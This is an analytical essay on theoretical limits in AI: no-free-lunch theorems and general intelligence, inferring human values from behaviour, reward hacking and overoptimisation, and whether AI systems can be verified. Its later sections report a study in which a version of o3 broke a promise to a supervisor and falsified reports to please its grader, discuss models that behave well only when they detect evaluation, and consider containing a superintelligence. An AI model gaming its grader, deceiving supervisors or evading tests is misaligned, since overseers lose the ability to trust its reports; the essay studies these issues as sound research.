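A calculation in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues, 2024) shows how general learning can be compatible with the no-free-lunch theorems. If a researcher tests 100 million models on 20,000 held-back examples and picks the best, then with 99% probability its true error rate is less than 2.4 percentage points above its measured one. (The paper prints 3.4, which is what its formula gives for 10,000 examples.) This holds even if the labels were decided by coin tosses, though the chosen model's measured error would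 then be close to 50%. Cross-validation therefore gives a reliable estimate of how good the best model is, but whether any of the models is good depends on how the labels arise in the world.

Wolpert objects that guarantees like this one hold the unknown true labelling fixed and average over possible datasets, even though the researcher already has the actual dataset. This is part of an old argument between Bayesian statisticians and their opponents, which the no-free-lunch theorems don't settle.

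### Simple data and simple learners

Goldblum and colleagues argue that real data from very different fields have low Kolmogorov complexity, and that neural networks favour simple patterns. If so, one kind of learner could do well in many fields.

They first showed that real labels are compressible, which random labels almost never are. A trained network gives each possible label a probability, and a label with probability p takes about −log₂ p bits to record. If the network gives the right label a probability of 0.9, recording that label takes only 0.15 bits instead of 1. Even with the compressed network and the decoding program included, the total was well below the size of the raw labels for most of the tabular datasets they tried and for two standard image datasets.

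Convolutional networks are designed for images, where neighbouring pixels are related. Goldblum and colleagues then tested them on tables about airline delays, clicks on web pages and other subjects. They turned the tables into "images" with one pixel for each column, so a pixel's position meant nothing. The networks still predicted well, and a mathematical bound based on how much each trained network could be compressed accounted for most of their accuracy.

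They also tested language models on number sequences generated by short formulas. For example, (2 + i) × i gives 0, 3, 8, 15 and so on. The probability that GPT-3 assigned to a sequence fell exponentially as the shortest formula for it grew longer, and larger versions of GPT-3 gave simple sequences higher probabilities than smaller versions did. GPT-2 models with random weights, which had never seen any text, also produced simple, repetitive sequences far more often than chance would, so training text may not be the only source of GPT-3's preference.

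The last experiment concerned dataset size. Practitioners usually choose a small network when they have few examples and a large one when they have many. Goldblum and colleagues combined the outputs of a small image network and a large one, and penalised the combination for relying on the large one. The combined model worked well on both small and large datasets, so nobody had to choose between the networks by hand.

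This is good evidence that one family of learners can serve many kinds of data, but public datasets may be simpler than the world at large, since people have little reason to publish a table in which no column helps predict another. Low complexity also isn't enough to make data learnable in practice. A short program with a short key can encrypt a message so well that no feasible learner finds the pattern. Goldblum and colleagues note that standard transformers, the networks behind most language models, do a bounded amount of computation on each input, so they can't carry out many simple algorithms.

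### Is simplicity a free lunch?

A preference for simplicity is itself an assumption about the world. Its purest form is Solomonoff induction, which considers every program that could have produced the data and halves a program's weight for each extra bit of length. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, argue that it can handle any inductive inference problem, though no computer can run it exactly. Tor Lattimore and Hutter later used similar ideas against the no-free-lunch theorems. Wolpert replies that Lattimore and Hutter merely assume a prior that favours short programs, then show that some methods do better under it. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) likewise concludes that a preference for simplicity can be justified only relative to a choice of model.

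Wolpert is right about the logic. Nobody can derive the simplicity of the world from the theorem, or from past data without assuming that the future will resemble the past. But the assumption is much weaker than the one that people usually take the theorem to demand. A researcher doesn't need to know in advance whether the data will be about airline delays or photographs, only that they are likely to contain patterns simple enough for a feasible learner to find. (Simplicity doesn't rescue every kind of inference, and a separate no-free-lunch result shows it failing when the task is to infer people's values from their behaviour.)

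Goldblum and colleagues go a little too far when they write that the theorems "should play no part" in discussions of how to build models. Their experiments offer an answer to the question Wolpert thinks researchers should ask, whether a method's inductive biases match the problems it will be used on.

### Chollet and Yudkowsky

In 2017 François Chollet, who created the Keras software for building neural networks, published an essay called "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". He argued against the idea that an AI slightly better than humans at solving problems could design better AIs, which would design better ones still. One of his arguments was that "there is no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that we know this for a fact because no problem-solving algorithm beats chance across all possible problems. He considered human intelligence to be specialised in the problem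 of being human.

Eliezer Yudkowsky replied for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). The core of the reply is a series of increasingly general ways to predict a coin that may be biased:

- One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73. It is ideal for one coin and bad for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50%, and after a few hundred tosses it does about as well as the fixed rule on the 0.73 coin. It also works for a coin that lands heads 7% of the time.
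- A person can also notice that a sequence repeats heads, tails, tails. Laplace's rule would only learn that a third of the tosses are heads.
- Solomonoff induction would learn any pattern that a short enough program can generate.

No item on this list beats guessing if all sequences are equally likely. But someone who believed all sequences were equally likely would still expect tails half the time after seeing a thousand heads in a row. In a world with patterns, the later items succeed in more environments than the earlier ones, and they lose little even when the coin is fair. Yudkowsky concludes that humans are more general than octopuses in a meaningful sense, and that humans can walk on the Moon because induction still works there.

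Yudkowsky wins this exchange, because if the theorem showed that AI can't be general, it would equally show that people are no better at solving problems than octopuses. Averaged over all possible problems, the two perform equally well. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, whom Yudkowsky quotes, said that citing the theorem to show anything useful about AI's limits is "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky's reply doesn't establish that an intelligence explosion will happen, and he says it isn't meant to. Chollet's other arguments, such as those about the importance of bodies and culture, depend on evidence about minds and not on this theorem.

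### LeCun and Hassabis

The argument resurfaced in December 2025, when Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner who was then leaving Meta, dismissed the concept of general intelligence on a podcast. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports his claim that people only seem general to themselves and are bad at chess, for example. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence. Hassabis accepted that the no-free-lunch theorem forces any finite system to specialise to some degree. But he argued that brains and the large models behind today's AI are approximately Turing machines (idealised computers with unlimited memory), so in principle they could learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data.

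Hassabis's claim about learning is false if taken literally. A Turing machine can run any program, but a learner has to find the right program from data, and Putnam's construction shows that every computable predictor fails on some computable sequence. This matters little in practice, because each such sequence is built to make one particular predictor fail. But it does mean that the ability to run any program is a poor definition of general intelligence.

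*AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and a co-author, 2026) takes the other side, arguing that human brains can represent only an infinitesimal fraction of all possible functions. The same is true of every finite device. With 50 yes-or-no inputs there are about 10^15 possible cases, and so about 2^(10^15) ways to label them yes or no, while a device that stores 10^14 bits can be in at most 2^(10^14) states. The fraction is negligible for a chess program, a human and any AI anyone will ever build, so it can't be used to judge which of them is more general.

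Goldfeder and colleagues also restate the theorem in terms of energy: a system that spreads finite energy over infinitely many tasks has almost none for each. This is a different argument, because the no-free-lunch theorems hold however much energy a learner has, and the energy argument assumes that effort spent on one task doesn't help with others. They acknowledge that learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share structure and can hurt when they compete.

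Their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't also fold our laundry. They allow an exception for a system that routes different tasks to different specialised parts. This is a large concession, because such a system is general to its users. The theorem is also about learning methods, not trained systems. If one method can train both a protein specialist and a laundry specialist, the theorem gives no reason to think the two must stay separate.

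The disagreement about what is possible is smaller than it sounds. Hassabis has defined AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can. Goldfeder and colleagues reject this definition because it isn't "general", not because the theorem makes it infeasible. They make that objection only to definitions that cover all computable environments or demand strong performance across a wide range of tasks. They propose a more ambitious goal than Hassabis's, an AI that can learn to exceed humans at any task humans can do and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do.

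### What general-purpose models do now

Neither man thought that AGI had arrived. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Hassabis had said current systems were "nowhere near" it and that LeCun had rejected language models as a route to human-level intelligence. But AI models have become much more general since Chollet's essay, when the best-known systems each did one thing, such as playing Go. Mukunda (2026), in *The AI folks don't seem to understand intelligence*, notes that OpenAI announced that its models had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems in mathematics, three years after it said they were good at grade-school maths. According to The Decoder, Oriol Vinyals, who helps to lead Google's Gemini programme, said in 2026 that seven years earlier he would probably have called today's models AGI. He thought they still could not learn from experience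 or produce real breakthroughs, though the Navier–Stokes solution that OpenAI announced would surely count as one. Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* describes an article arguing that we credit individual people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence.

None of this contradicts Wolpert, because mathematics, programming and conversation are a tiny share of all possible problems. The theorems allow a method to do well on all three if it does worse on problems that don't arise in practice. AISafety.info, a site that explains AI risk, makes the same point in response to people who cite the theorems to dismiss worries about AGI. LeCun may still be right that language models will hit a limit, but that will depend on how they learn, not on their average performance across all possible problems.

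### Inductive bias and the case for tailoring

The theorems were useful in drawing attention to inductive bias, a learner's built-in preference for some explanations of the data over others. The counting proof shows that a learner without one can't generalise, which Sterkenburg and Grünwald call the central insight of machine learning. It is hard to say how much of the attention the theorems caused. By Wolpert's count, the search version alone had more than 10,000 citations by summer 2020, but Satosi Watanabe had published a forerunner of the argument in 1969. The clearest practical gain Wolpert describes came from noticing the similarity between the learning and search theorems. Researchers borrowed techniques from learning, including cross-validation, to tune search programs while they ran, and the programs improved in tests.

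Other researchers reduced the theorems to the slogan that no algorithm is best for everything, so each problem needs its own. Goldblum and colleagues say that papers regularly use the theorems this way, and cite four examples from 1999 to 2013. These examples show that the argument was in circulation, but not that it stopped anyone from building general methods. The field moved toward such methods, as a few kinds of networks, and eventually transformers, replaced systems designed by hand for images or text. Researchers also had a better reason than the theorems to tailor their algorithms, because built-in knowledge of a subject can make up for a shortage of data.

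The no-free-lunch theorems don't imply that we need an expert to choose a suitable algorithm for each dataset. An expert who does this is also a learner, with a rule for getting from data to predictions. Averaged over all possible worlds, the expert does no better than a single algorithm applied to everything, or than random guessing.

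## Can human values be inferred from behaviour and safely optimised?

A preference for simple explanations helps with many kinds of learning, but it fails when the task is to infer from people's behaviour what they want, which matters a great deal for alignment. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) programs observe someone's actions and infer a reward function that would explain them, which an AI system could then pursue on the person's behalf. One theorem shows that this inference needs assumptions that no amount of observation can supply. Another shows that almost any error in the inferred reward function leaves some way for optimisation to make things worse.

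### One choice, three explanations

Suppose Dana has cake with her coffee every afternoon, although the café also sells fruit. At least three explanations fit:

- Dana is perfectly rational and likes cake. Cake has a reward of 1 and fruit 0, and she picks the higher.
- Dana is perfectly perverse and dislikes cake. Cake has a reward of −1 and fruit 0, and she picks the lower.
- Dana has a fixed habit and wants nothing. Both have a reward of 0, and she takes the cake regardless.

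A helpful assistant would bring cake in the first case, hide it in the second and not bother in the third. Watching Dana for longer won't show which explanation is right, because all three predict cake every time.

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) proves that behaviour alone can't determine a person's reward function. The paper describes a person by a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward function into a policy, a rule for what to do in every situation. For any policy and any reward function, some planner produces that policy from that reward function, because a planner can ignore the reward function it is given. The theorem assumes that the observer already knows the whole policy, so better data on behaviour can't help.

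The assistant can't guarantee low regret by acting cautiously either, where regret is the gap between the best achievable reward and the reward it achieves. Negating a reward function R swaps its best and worst outcomes, so the assistant's regrets under R and −R add up to the full gap between the best and worst achievable rewards. At least one of the two regrets must therefore be at least half that gap. For example, if the assistant tosses a coin to choose between cake and fruit, its expected regret is exactly half the gap whether Dana likes or dislikes cake.

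### Why simplicity doesn't help

Armstrong and Mindermann show that a preference for simplicity, the usual way around no-free-lunch results, fails here. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the explanation. Any explanation that fits has to reproduce Dana's whole policy, so it can't be much shorter than the shortest description of that policy. The three explanations above add only a line or two to that description, such as "give a reward of 1 to whatever Dana does", so they are all about as simple as an explanation can be.

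Dana's friends would probably give a longer explanation, perhaps that she wants to be healthy but gives in to cake when she can smell it. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that any explanation people would find reasonable contains a lot of extra detail. They argue that this is because judgements about what counts as a bias vary between cultures and even with the order in which questions are asked.

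Another part of their argument doesn't need the conjecture. Take any explanation, reverse the sign of the reward function, and have the planner pursue the opposite of whatever reward function it receives. The behaviour is identical, and the program is longer by about two minus signs. Simplicity can't separate a person's values from their exact opposite. (Somebody could invent a programming language in which the right explanation has the shortest code, but they would have to know the right explanation first.)

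Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the observer has to add "normative assumptions" about what people are likely to want or what counts as roughly rational. They compare this with David Hume's point that nobody can derive an "ought" from an "is". But they see "no reason for despair". People constantly judge what others want and where they have made mistakes, and they often agree, so they must already share such assumptions.

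### Supplying the assumptions

The oldest assumption is that people are rational, perhaps with some random error. This rules out the perverse Dana but doesn't determine a unique reward function. Suppose a commuter gets a reward of 10 for reaching home. Add a point for every stop closer to home and subtract one for every stop further away. The extra points add up to the same total on every route home, so the best route doesn't change. In general, adding γE[Φ(s′)] − Φ(s) to the reward for every action leaves the best behaviour unchanged, where s is the current state, s′ the next one, γ the discount on future rewards and Φ any function of the state. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that, for a standard model of a nearly rational agent in a known environment, behaviour identifies the reward function only up to additions of this kind.

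This ambiguity is harmless until the environment changes. An inferred reward function might include a bonus for boarding a certain train because it took the commuter closer to home. If the railway reroutes the train, the function still rewards boarding it, which is now the wrong choice. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that a model can fit behaviour perfectly and still make wrong predictions about new conditions, though some important predictions are the same whichever reward function one picks.

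Other researchers replaced the assumption of rationality with models of particular mistakes, such as the inconsistent impatience that people often show. Someone may prefer $100 today to $110 tomorrow, yet prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30. Owain Evans and colleagues were already inferring preferences from behaviour like this in 2015, so the theorem can't have started that line of work. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, doubt that any model of human error will be fully accurate. They ask how wrong a model can be before it leads to false conclusions about what someone wants, and they derive exact conditions for the most common models. Their question is more useful to an engineer than whether behaviour alone is enough to infer preferences.

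RLHF has its own version of the problem, because it treats near-random choices as a sign of weak preferences. Xing (2026), in *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, points out that a comparison may be hard because the answers are close or because the difference is hidden, as when a fluent answer contains a subtle falsehood. In Xing's model, the log-odds of choosing an answer equal its advantage in value multiplied by the labeller's attention, plus a term for habits such as favouring a familiar format. If we ignore habits, labellers choose the better answer 52.5% of the time both when its advantage is 2 and their attention is 0.05, and when its advantage is 0.1 and their attention is 1, or full. Researchers can't distinguish these cases by collecting more comparisons of the same kind.

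Other measurements might reveal what single choices do not. In a separate dataset of perceptual judgements, Xing found that response times, unlike single choices, carried information about the size of a difference. Xing also found more cyclic patterns in Chatbot Arena votes than chance would explain. Uneven attention would produce such patterns, but so would lasting disagreement between groups of voters.

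### Can an experiment reveal a bias?

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) studies a user who repeatedly chooses between options that either succeed or fail, like slot machines. Suppose the user fails to notice a quarter of the successes. A machine that pays out 80% of the time then seems to pay out 60% of the time, and the user behaves exactly like an unbiased person whose machine really pays out 60%. An observer who sees only the choices can't distinguish the two, however long they watch.

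However, an experiment can detect confirmation bias, in which people discount failures that contradict their expectations. The observer makes the user's favourite option fail many times in a row. An unbiased user eventually gives up on it, while a user with a strong enough bias keeps choosing it. This test can't detect a user who overlooks successes, because that user sees every forced failure just as an unbiased user would.

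The experiment works because Biechy and colleagues consider only two types of user, who start with the same beliefs and learn by the same rule. Armstrong and Mindermann allow every possible planner, and their observer already knows how the person would respond to a run of failures, so the observer would learn nothing new from the experiment. Experiments become informative only after researchers have restricted the kinds of mind they consider possible.

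### Do language models already carry the assumptions?

Language models learn from text in which people explain each other's actions, so they may have absorbed the assumptions people share. *From Weights to Words* (Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas, 2026) gives the example of a student who chooses Brown University over Penn State. A person would guess that the student wanted small classes, but a standard preference model gives equal weight to the possibility that the student wanted a university that comes earlier in the alphabet.

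Their method asks a language model for reasons why someone might make each choice, condenses the reasons into about ten factors, and trains the preference model in terms of those factors. In experiments with 450 people on moral dilemmas and 449 on films, this predicted new choices better than random factors. Letting people correct the model's inferences improved the predictions further.

Accurate prediction isn't enough to show that the model has captured what people want, since all three explanations of Dana's cake predict her choices perfectly. More relevant evidence is that participants preferred the method's descriptions of their preferences to alternatives. This test relies on people's own accounts of what they want, which is also a normative assumption, though a reasonable one for films.

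Yechiam and Tarabeih (2026), in *Mimicry Without Understanding*, found evidence that language models may misread people's preferences. They told GPT-4o and Qwen 2.5 about two currencies of equal value, Tenits and Tanas, and said that people prefer 12 Tenits to 11 Tanas. Anyone would prefer the larger amount, so this doesn't show which currency people like. Yet the models later favoured Tenits when choosing between gambles. They also became more averse to losses after reading research that described loss aversion as a bias. But the experiments measured the models' own choices, so the models may have copied people without inferring anything about them. Both models are also now well out of date.

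Language models therefore seem to offer a useful starting point for everyday choices. Cases where people disagree about whether a choice was a mistake are harder, because the models' training text will contain the same disagreement.

### When is a proxy safe to optimise?

Even if the inference goes well, it may produce a proxy, a reward function that is close to the true one but not identical. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) calls the two functions "hackable" if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Increasing a system's proxy reward could then reduce its true reward.

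"Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking" gives the example of a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic ranks cleaning the attic above cleaning the other two rooms, although the owner would prefer the two rooms. A proxy that rewards the attic and the bedroom never reverses the owner's ranking of two sets of rooms, so it is safe even though it ignores the kitchen.

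The second proxy is safe only if the robot always or never cleans a given room. A robot that cleans the attic half the time and does nothing else averages 0.5 on both the proxy and value to the owner. A robot that always cleans the kitchen and nothing else scores 0 on the proxy but is worth 1 to the owner, so the proxy ranks the worse robot higher.

Skalse and colleagues prove that when the domain includes every stochastic policy, meaning every policy that may choose at random, the only unhackable proxies are those that rank all policies exactly as the true reward function does, and trivial ones that value all policies equally. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each state. Expected reward is a weighted sum of these frequencies, so each reward function has a single direction of steepest improvement. Let a and b be these directions for the proxy and the true reward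 function, each scaled to length 1. If they differ, a small step in the direction a − b raises the proxy's score and lowers the true one.

The argument requires only that a policy can be changed slightly in any direction and remain in the domain. It therefore still holds when the domain is limited to policies that score nearly as well as possible on the proxy, or to nearly deterministic policies.

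It can fail when the domain is finite, because the step may lead to a policy that isn't on the list. Skalse and colleagues find a safe proxy in that case by gradually changing the true reward function until it is about to reverse its ranking of some pair of policies, and stopping when the two are tied. In the robot example, this can be done by lowering the kitchen's reward from 1 to 0. According to the original theorem, a nontrivial safe proxy exists for any finite set with at least two different policies. This is slightly wrong, because with exactly two policies of unequal value, a nontrivial proxy either ranks them correctly, and so is equivalent to the true reward function, or ranks them wrongly, and so isn't safe. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) gives a corrected version, which requires policies whose frequencies don't all lie on one line.

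A computer can store only finitely many versions of a model, so strictly speaking the finite case covers every real system. This helps little in practice, because the safe proxy might differ from the true reward function only by treating two policies as equal, and finding it would require knowing the true reward function. The finite case is more useful when the list of policies is very short. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) applies the definition to just two policies, a reference policy and the best one according to the learned reward function. The developer then needs to know only whether training has made the system worse than the reference.

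Skalse and colleagues conclude that developers must prevent reward hacking by restricting the possible policies or limiting optimisation. The theorem supports limiting optimisation only indirectly. Even a tiny region around the original model allows steps in every direction, so the proxy still ranks some pair of policies in it wrongly, but a small step can do only a little damage.

Skalse and colleagues also write that learned reward functions are almost certainly hackable "and so cannot be safely optimized", which goes further than their proof. One wrongly ranked pair of policies is enough to make a proxy hackable, and training may never come near that pair. They acknowledge that hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking and that their definition is arguably too strict. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition clearly too restrictive and proposes defining hacking as falling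 below some threshold of true reward.

### How much optimisation is too much?

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) tested experimentally a question that the theorem leaves open. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large "gold" reward model to stand in for the true reward function. They trained smaller proxy models on its choices, then optimised against these proxies using either reinforcement learning or best-of-n, which generates n answers and keeps the one that the proxy scores highest.

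The gold score first rose and then fell. For best-of-n, it followed the formula d(α − βd), where d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the system's answers have moved from the original model's. The constants α and β depend on the proxy. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose the formula from results for n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted results up to 60,000. Larger proxies and more data gave better gold scores, but proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were hardly better than chance. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found a similar rise and fall in methods that train on comparisons without a separate reward model.

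The theorem shows that such a fall is possible, but not whether training will reach it or how far the score will drop. Nor did the theorem lead to the discovery of the problem. The two papers appeared a month apart, and engineers had already seen the effect many times.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, connect the safe amount of optimisation to the amount of data. In their model, the average true gain is at most

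σ√(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}),

where K is the limit on KL divergence, M the number of comparisons, σ the spread in the true value of answers, and p the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given prompt. Once K exceeds the logarithm, further optimisation can't increase the guaranteed maximum. Doubling the useful limit means roughly squaring the data, for example from 10,000 comparisons to something like 100 million, and even that raises the maximum gain by only about 41%. In experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons, a law of this form explained 97% to 99% of the variation in the gains. The bound shows where optimisation stops helping, but not how much harm it does after that. The experiments also used a model as the judge, so they leave out the human errors that Armstrong and Mindermann worried about.

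### Models that learn to please the grader

A system can also behave well during training for the wrong reason. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) defines reward-seeking as the degree to which a model bases its behaviour on what it believes its grader rewards. As long as the grader rewards what the developer wants, a reward-seeking model and an aligned one behave the same way.

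This resembles the problem of Dana's cake but is easier to solve, because the two models behave differently once they believe the grader and the developer disagree, whereas the explanations of Dana's choice predict the same behaviour in every situation. Højmark and colleagues created such beliefs by training two copies of a model on thousands of invented documents. In one copy's documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and in the other's the roles were reversed.

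They applied this to several stages of one training run of OpenAI's o3 that included no safety training. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but could finish its task only by using it. The table shows how often the model broke its promise.

| Stage of training | Believes grader rewards finishing | Believes grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
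| Late | 87% | 9% |

The grader's wishes influenced the late version much more. A second test, in which the model could falsify reports, gave a similar result. Across 14 sets of coding tasks, the model increasingly adopted the grader's preferred style over that of users or leadership. Its behaviour changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader.

Training a model to cheat on tests had a similar effect. When the researchers swapped which coding style the grader preferred, the original gpt-oss-120b used the grader's style 33 percentage points more often on average, while a version that had learned to cheat used it 86 points more often. For another model, Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 points to 15.

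This is good evidence that reinforcement learning can make a model more sensitive to its grader, but the trend over time comes from one training run and mostly from short programming tasks. The method also assumes that the invented documents change the model's beliefs about the grader and little else.

The theorem of Skalse and colleagues predicts part of this. If the grader's rewards differ from what the developer wants, some policy will earn more reward from the grader while giving the developer a worse result, and the late version of o3 found one. But the theorem compares policies only by the rewards they earn, not by why a model follows them. If the grader never makes a mistake, a reward-seeking model can earn the highest true reward throughout training and still behave badly when it believes nobody is grading it.

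## Do undecidability and computational hardness prevent AI systems from being verified?

A model that behaves well only when it detects an evaluation will pass any test it recognises. Verification would avoid this problem by proving how a system behaves on every possible input. But no algorithm can do this for every program, and even for simple neural networks the known methods can take impractically long. Several papers conclude that nobody can verify advanced AI.

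### The halting problem and Rice's theorem

The halting problem is to work out whether a given program will finish or run forever on a given input. Alan Turing showed that no algorithm gets every case right, which makes the problem undecidable.

Suppose there were such an algorithm, H. Someone could then write a program D that reads the text of any program and uses H to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. D then does the opposite, looping forever if H outputs "stops" and stopping if H outputs "runs forever". When D is given its own text, H is wrong whichever result it outputs.

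Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues applied this result to harm in *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (2016; published in a journal in 2021). For any program T and input I, they construct a new program that runs T on I and then does something that harms people. They assume that running T hurts nobody, because a bare computation can't affect the outside world, so the new program is harmful only if T halts. An algorithm that could judge whether any given program is harmful would therefore solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

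Rice's theorem, from 1953, extends this to every property of what programs compute, as long as some programs have the property and others lack it. The proof uses the same trick. Suppose that a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, and that program Q has it. Write a program that first runs T on I and then does whatever Q does. If T halts, the new program computes the same thing as Q and has the property. If T runs forever, the new program never outputs anything and lacks it. (If the silent program has the property, the argument works for the opposite property.)

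Rice's theorem doesn't cover properties of a program's code. Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, gives the example of having at most 100 states, which is easy to check. Alfonseca and colleagues overlook this restriction when they apply the theorem to any property that some programs have and others don't. The restriction matters to designers because a program's structure can guarantee something about its behaviour. A program with no means of sending email will never send any, however hard it is to predict what else it will do.

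### What a designer can still prove

Undecidability rules out a single algorithm that judges every program correctly, but people can still prove that a particular program is safe. This is easy for a program that prints "hello" and stops. Rice's theorem applies to C and Java, yet tools check programs in both languages automatically. *Evaluating Software Verifiers for C, Java, and SV-LIB* (2026) reports on the fifteenth edition of a competition between such tools.

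Alfonseca and colleagues accept that verification works for restricted kinds of program, such as those that schedule trains. They argue that verification can't help with a superintelligence, which could run any program and would take the state of the world as its input.

A system that can run any program may still be easy to verify in some respects. If a computer's only output is a screen, no Python program it runs can open a valve at a chemical plant. The proof by Alfonseca and colleagues requires a machine that also carries out the harmful action whenever its program tells it to, and designers can choose not to build one. A superintelligence might still do harm by persuading whoever reads the screen. That is a serious worry, but it comes from how people respond to text, not from the halting problem.

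Their definition of containment is also demanding, because the controller has to block every harmful program and allow every harmless one. A controller that runs only programs it can prove harmless would never allow harm, but it would also block some harmless programs. The theorem doesn't determine how many useful programs such a controller would reject. For very capable systems, it might reject nearly all of them.

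### Systems built to halt

Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, recommend building AI from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve them. Their 2024 preprint, *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*, explains why halting helps. An ordinary feed-forward network does a fixed amount of computation on each input, so it always halts. If its inputs are L bits long, someone could in principle check all 2^L of them. This is hopeless in practice, because even a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels has 24,576 bits, which allows about 10^7,398 different images.

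A language model that runs in a loop as an agent may never halt, so Melo and colleagues suggest a counter that forces it into a final state after a set number of steps. They also describe a filter in which a judge function checks each output and replaces any it rejects with a harmless default. Every output of the whole system then satisfies the judge, and nobody has to verify the network inside it. They acknowledge that the difficulty is writing a judge that captures what people want.

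The title of the 2025 paper by Melo and colleagues overstates its result. It rests on the preprint's claim that guaranteeing that a system halts also makes its other properties decidable, which is true only if the inputs are limited as well. Consider a program that takes a number n, runs another program T for n steps, and does harm if T has stopped by then. It always halts, but some n triggers the harm if and only if T eventually halts, so no algorithm can tell for every T whether such a program is safe. Real systems have limited inputs and memory, so this objection does not rule out the proposal. Melo and colleagues also state that making alignment decidable does not achieve it.

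Gumbau Mezquita criticises the proposal for a different reason. Exhaustive search can determine whether one fixed, finite system is safe, but a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950 implies that no algorithm can certify a property across all possible finite systems. An AI that rewrites itself might become any of these systems. Gumbau Mezquita concludes that only a system whose behaviour has stopped changing can have a lasting safety certificate.

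That conclusion repeats the mistake of moving from "no algorithm works for every system" to "no proof works for this one". A heating controller might rewrite its own schedule every night but send all its commands through a few lines of code that it can't edit and that cap the temperature at 25°C. The cap provably holds even if the controller's behaviour keeps changing forever, although a similar limit on dishonesty would be much harder to write.

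### How hard is it to check a neural network?

An algorithm that always gives the right answer may still take too long to be useful. Guy Katz and colleagues showed in 2017 that this is probably true of checking even simple properties of ReLU networks. Each unit in these networks computes a weighted sum and outputs it, or outputs 0 if the sum is negative. The verifier checks whether any input within given limits breaks a simple condition on the outputs, such as the score for "turn left" staying below the score for "turn right".

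If we know which units are outputting 0, the network reduces to a linear formula and the question is easy. But 300 units can have up to 2^300 on-off patterns, or about 10^90. No fast method is likely to work for every network, because ReLU units can compute logical operations. If x and y are each 0 or 1, a unit with input x + y − 1 outputs 1 when both are 1 and 0 otherwise. Networks can therefore represent any logical formula, and deciding whether some input makes a formula true is NP-complete.

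*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) points out that this is only a worst-case result. Networks trained to do useful things may be much easier to verify than ones that encode difficult logic puzzles.

### Does the difficulty remain if a few errors are acceptable?

Yao (2025) claims in *The Alignment Trap* that checking strict safety is coNP-complete. One unsafe input is enough to show that a system fails, but there may be no comparably short proof that it passes. Yao considers systems that take m bits of input and can compute any logical formula. A system that acts safely whenever a formula is true, and unsafely otherwise, is perfectly safe only if the formula is true for all 2^m inputs. Checking that is a standard coNP-complete problem, so this part of the argument is correct, though it adds little to what Katz and colleagues had shown.

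Yao then extends the result to systems that may be unsafe on a small share ε of inputs. But the proof requires ε to be below 2^−m, which is less than a single input's share, so the extension still doesn't allow any unsafe inputs.

A realistic requirement such as 10^−9 falls outside the intractable region for any sufficiently complex system, although Yao places it "squarely within" that region. With an input of m = 30 bits, which is less than four characters of text, 2^−m is already smaller than 10^−9, and it shrinks further as the input gets longer.

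For larger tolerances, random testing is an alternative. If at least one input in a thousand is unsafe, about 4,600 random tests will find an unsafe one with 99% probability. For one in a billion, it takes about 4.6 billion tests, which is expensive but doesn't depend on how long the inputs are. (Distinguishing an error rate exactly at the tolerance from one barely above it would still be hard, but developers can leave a margin.)

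Random testing works only if the tests resemble real use. Yao reasonably objects that a capable system may seek out the rare cases in which its safeguards fail. An attacker may do the same. An acceptable error rate on random inputs therefore gives little assurance when the system or an attacker is searching for the errors.

Yao also offers a general "inheritance" theorem, which starts from results showing that perfectly safe systems have measure zero, meaning that randomly chosen parameters have zero probability of producing one. Under certain conditions, the theorem is meant to extend any such result to every positive tolerance ε. The proof picks a stricter tolerance δ, below ε, and assumes that every system safe to within ε is also safe to within δ. This gets the implication backwards, because a system can meet the looser tolerance without meeting the stricter one.

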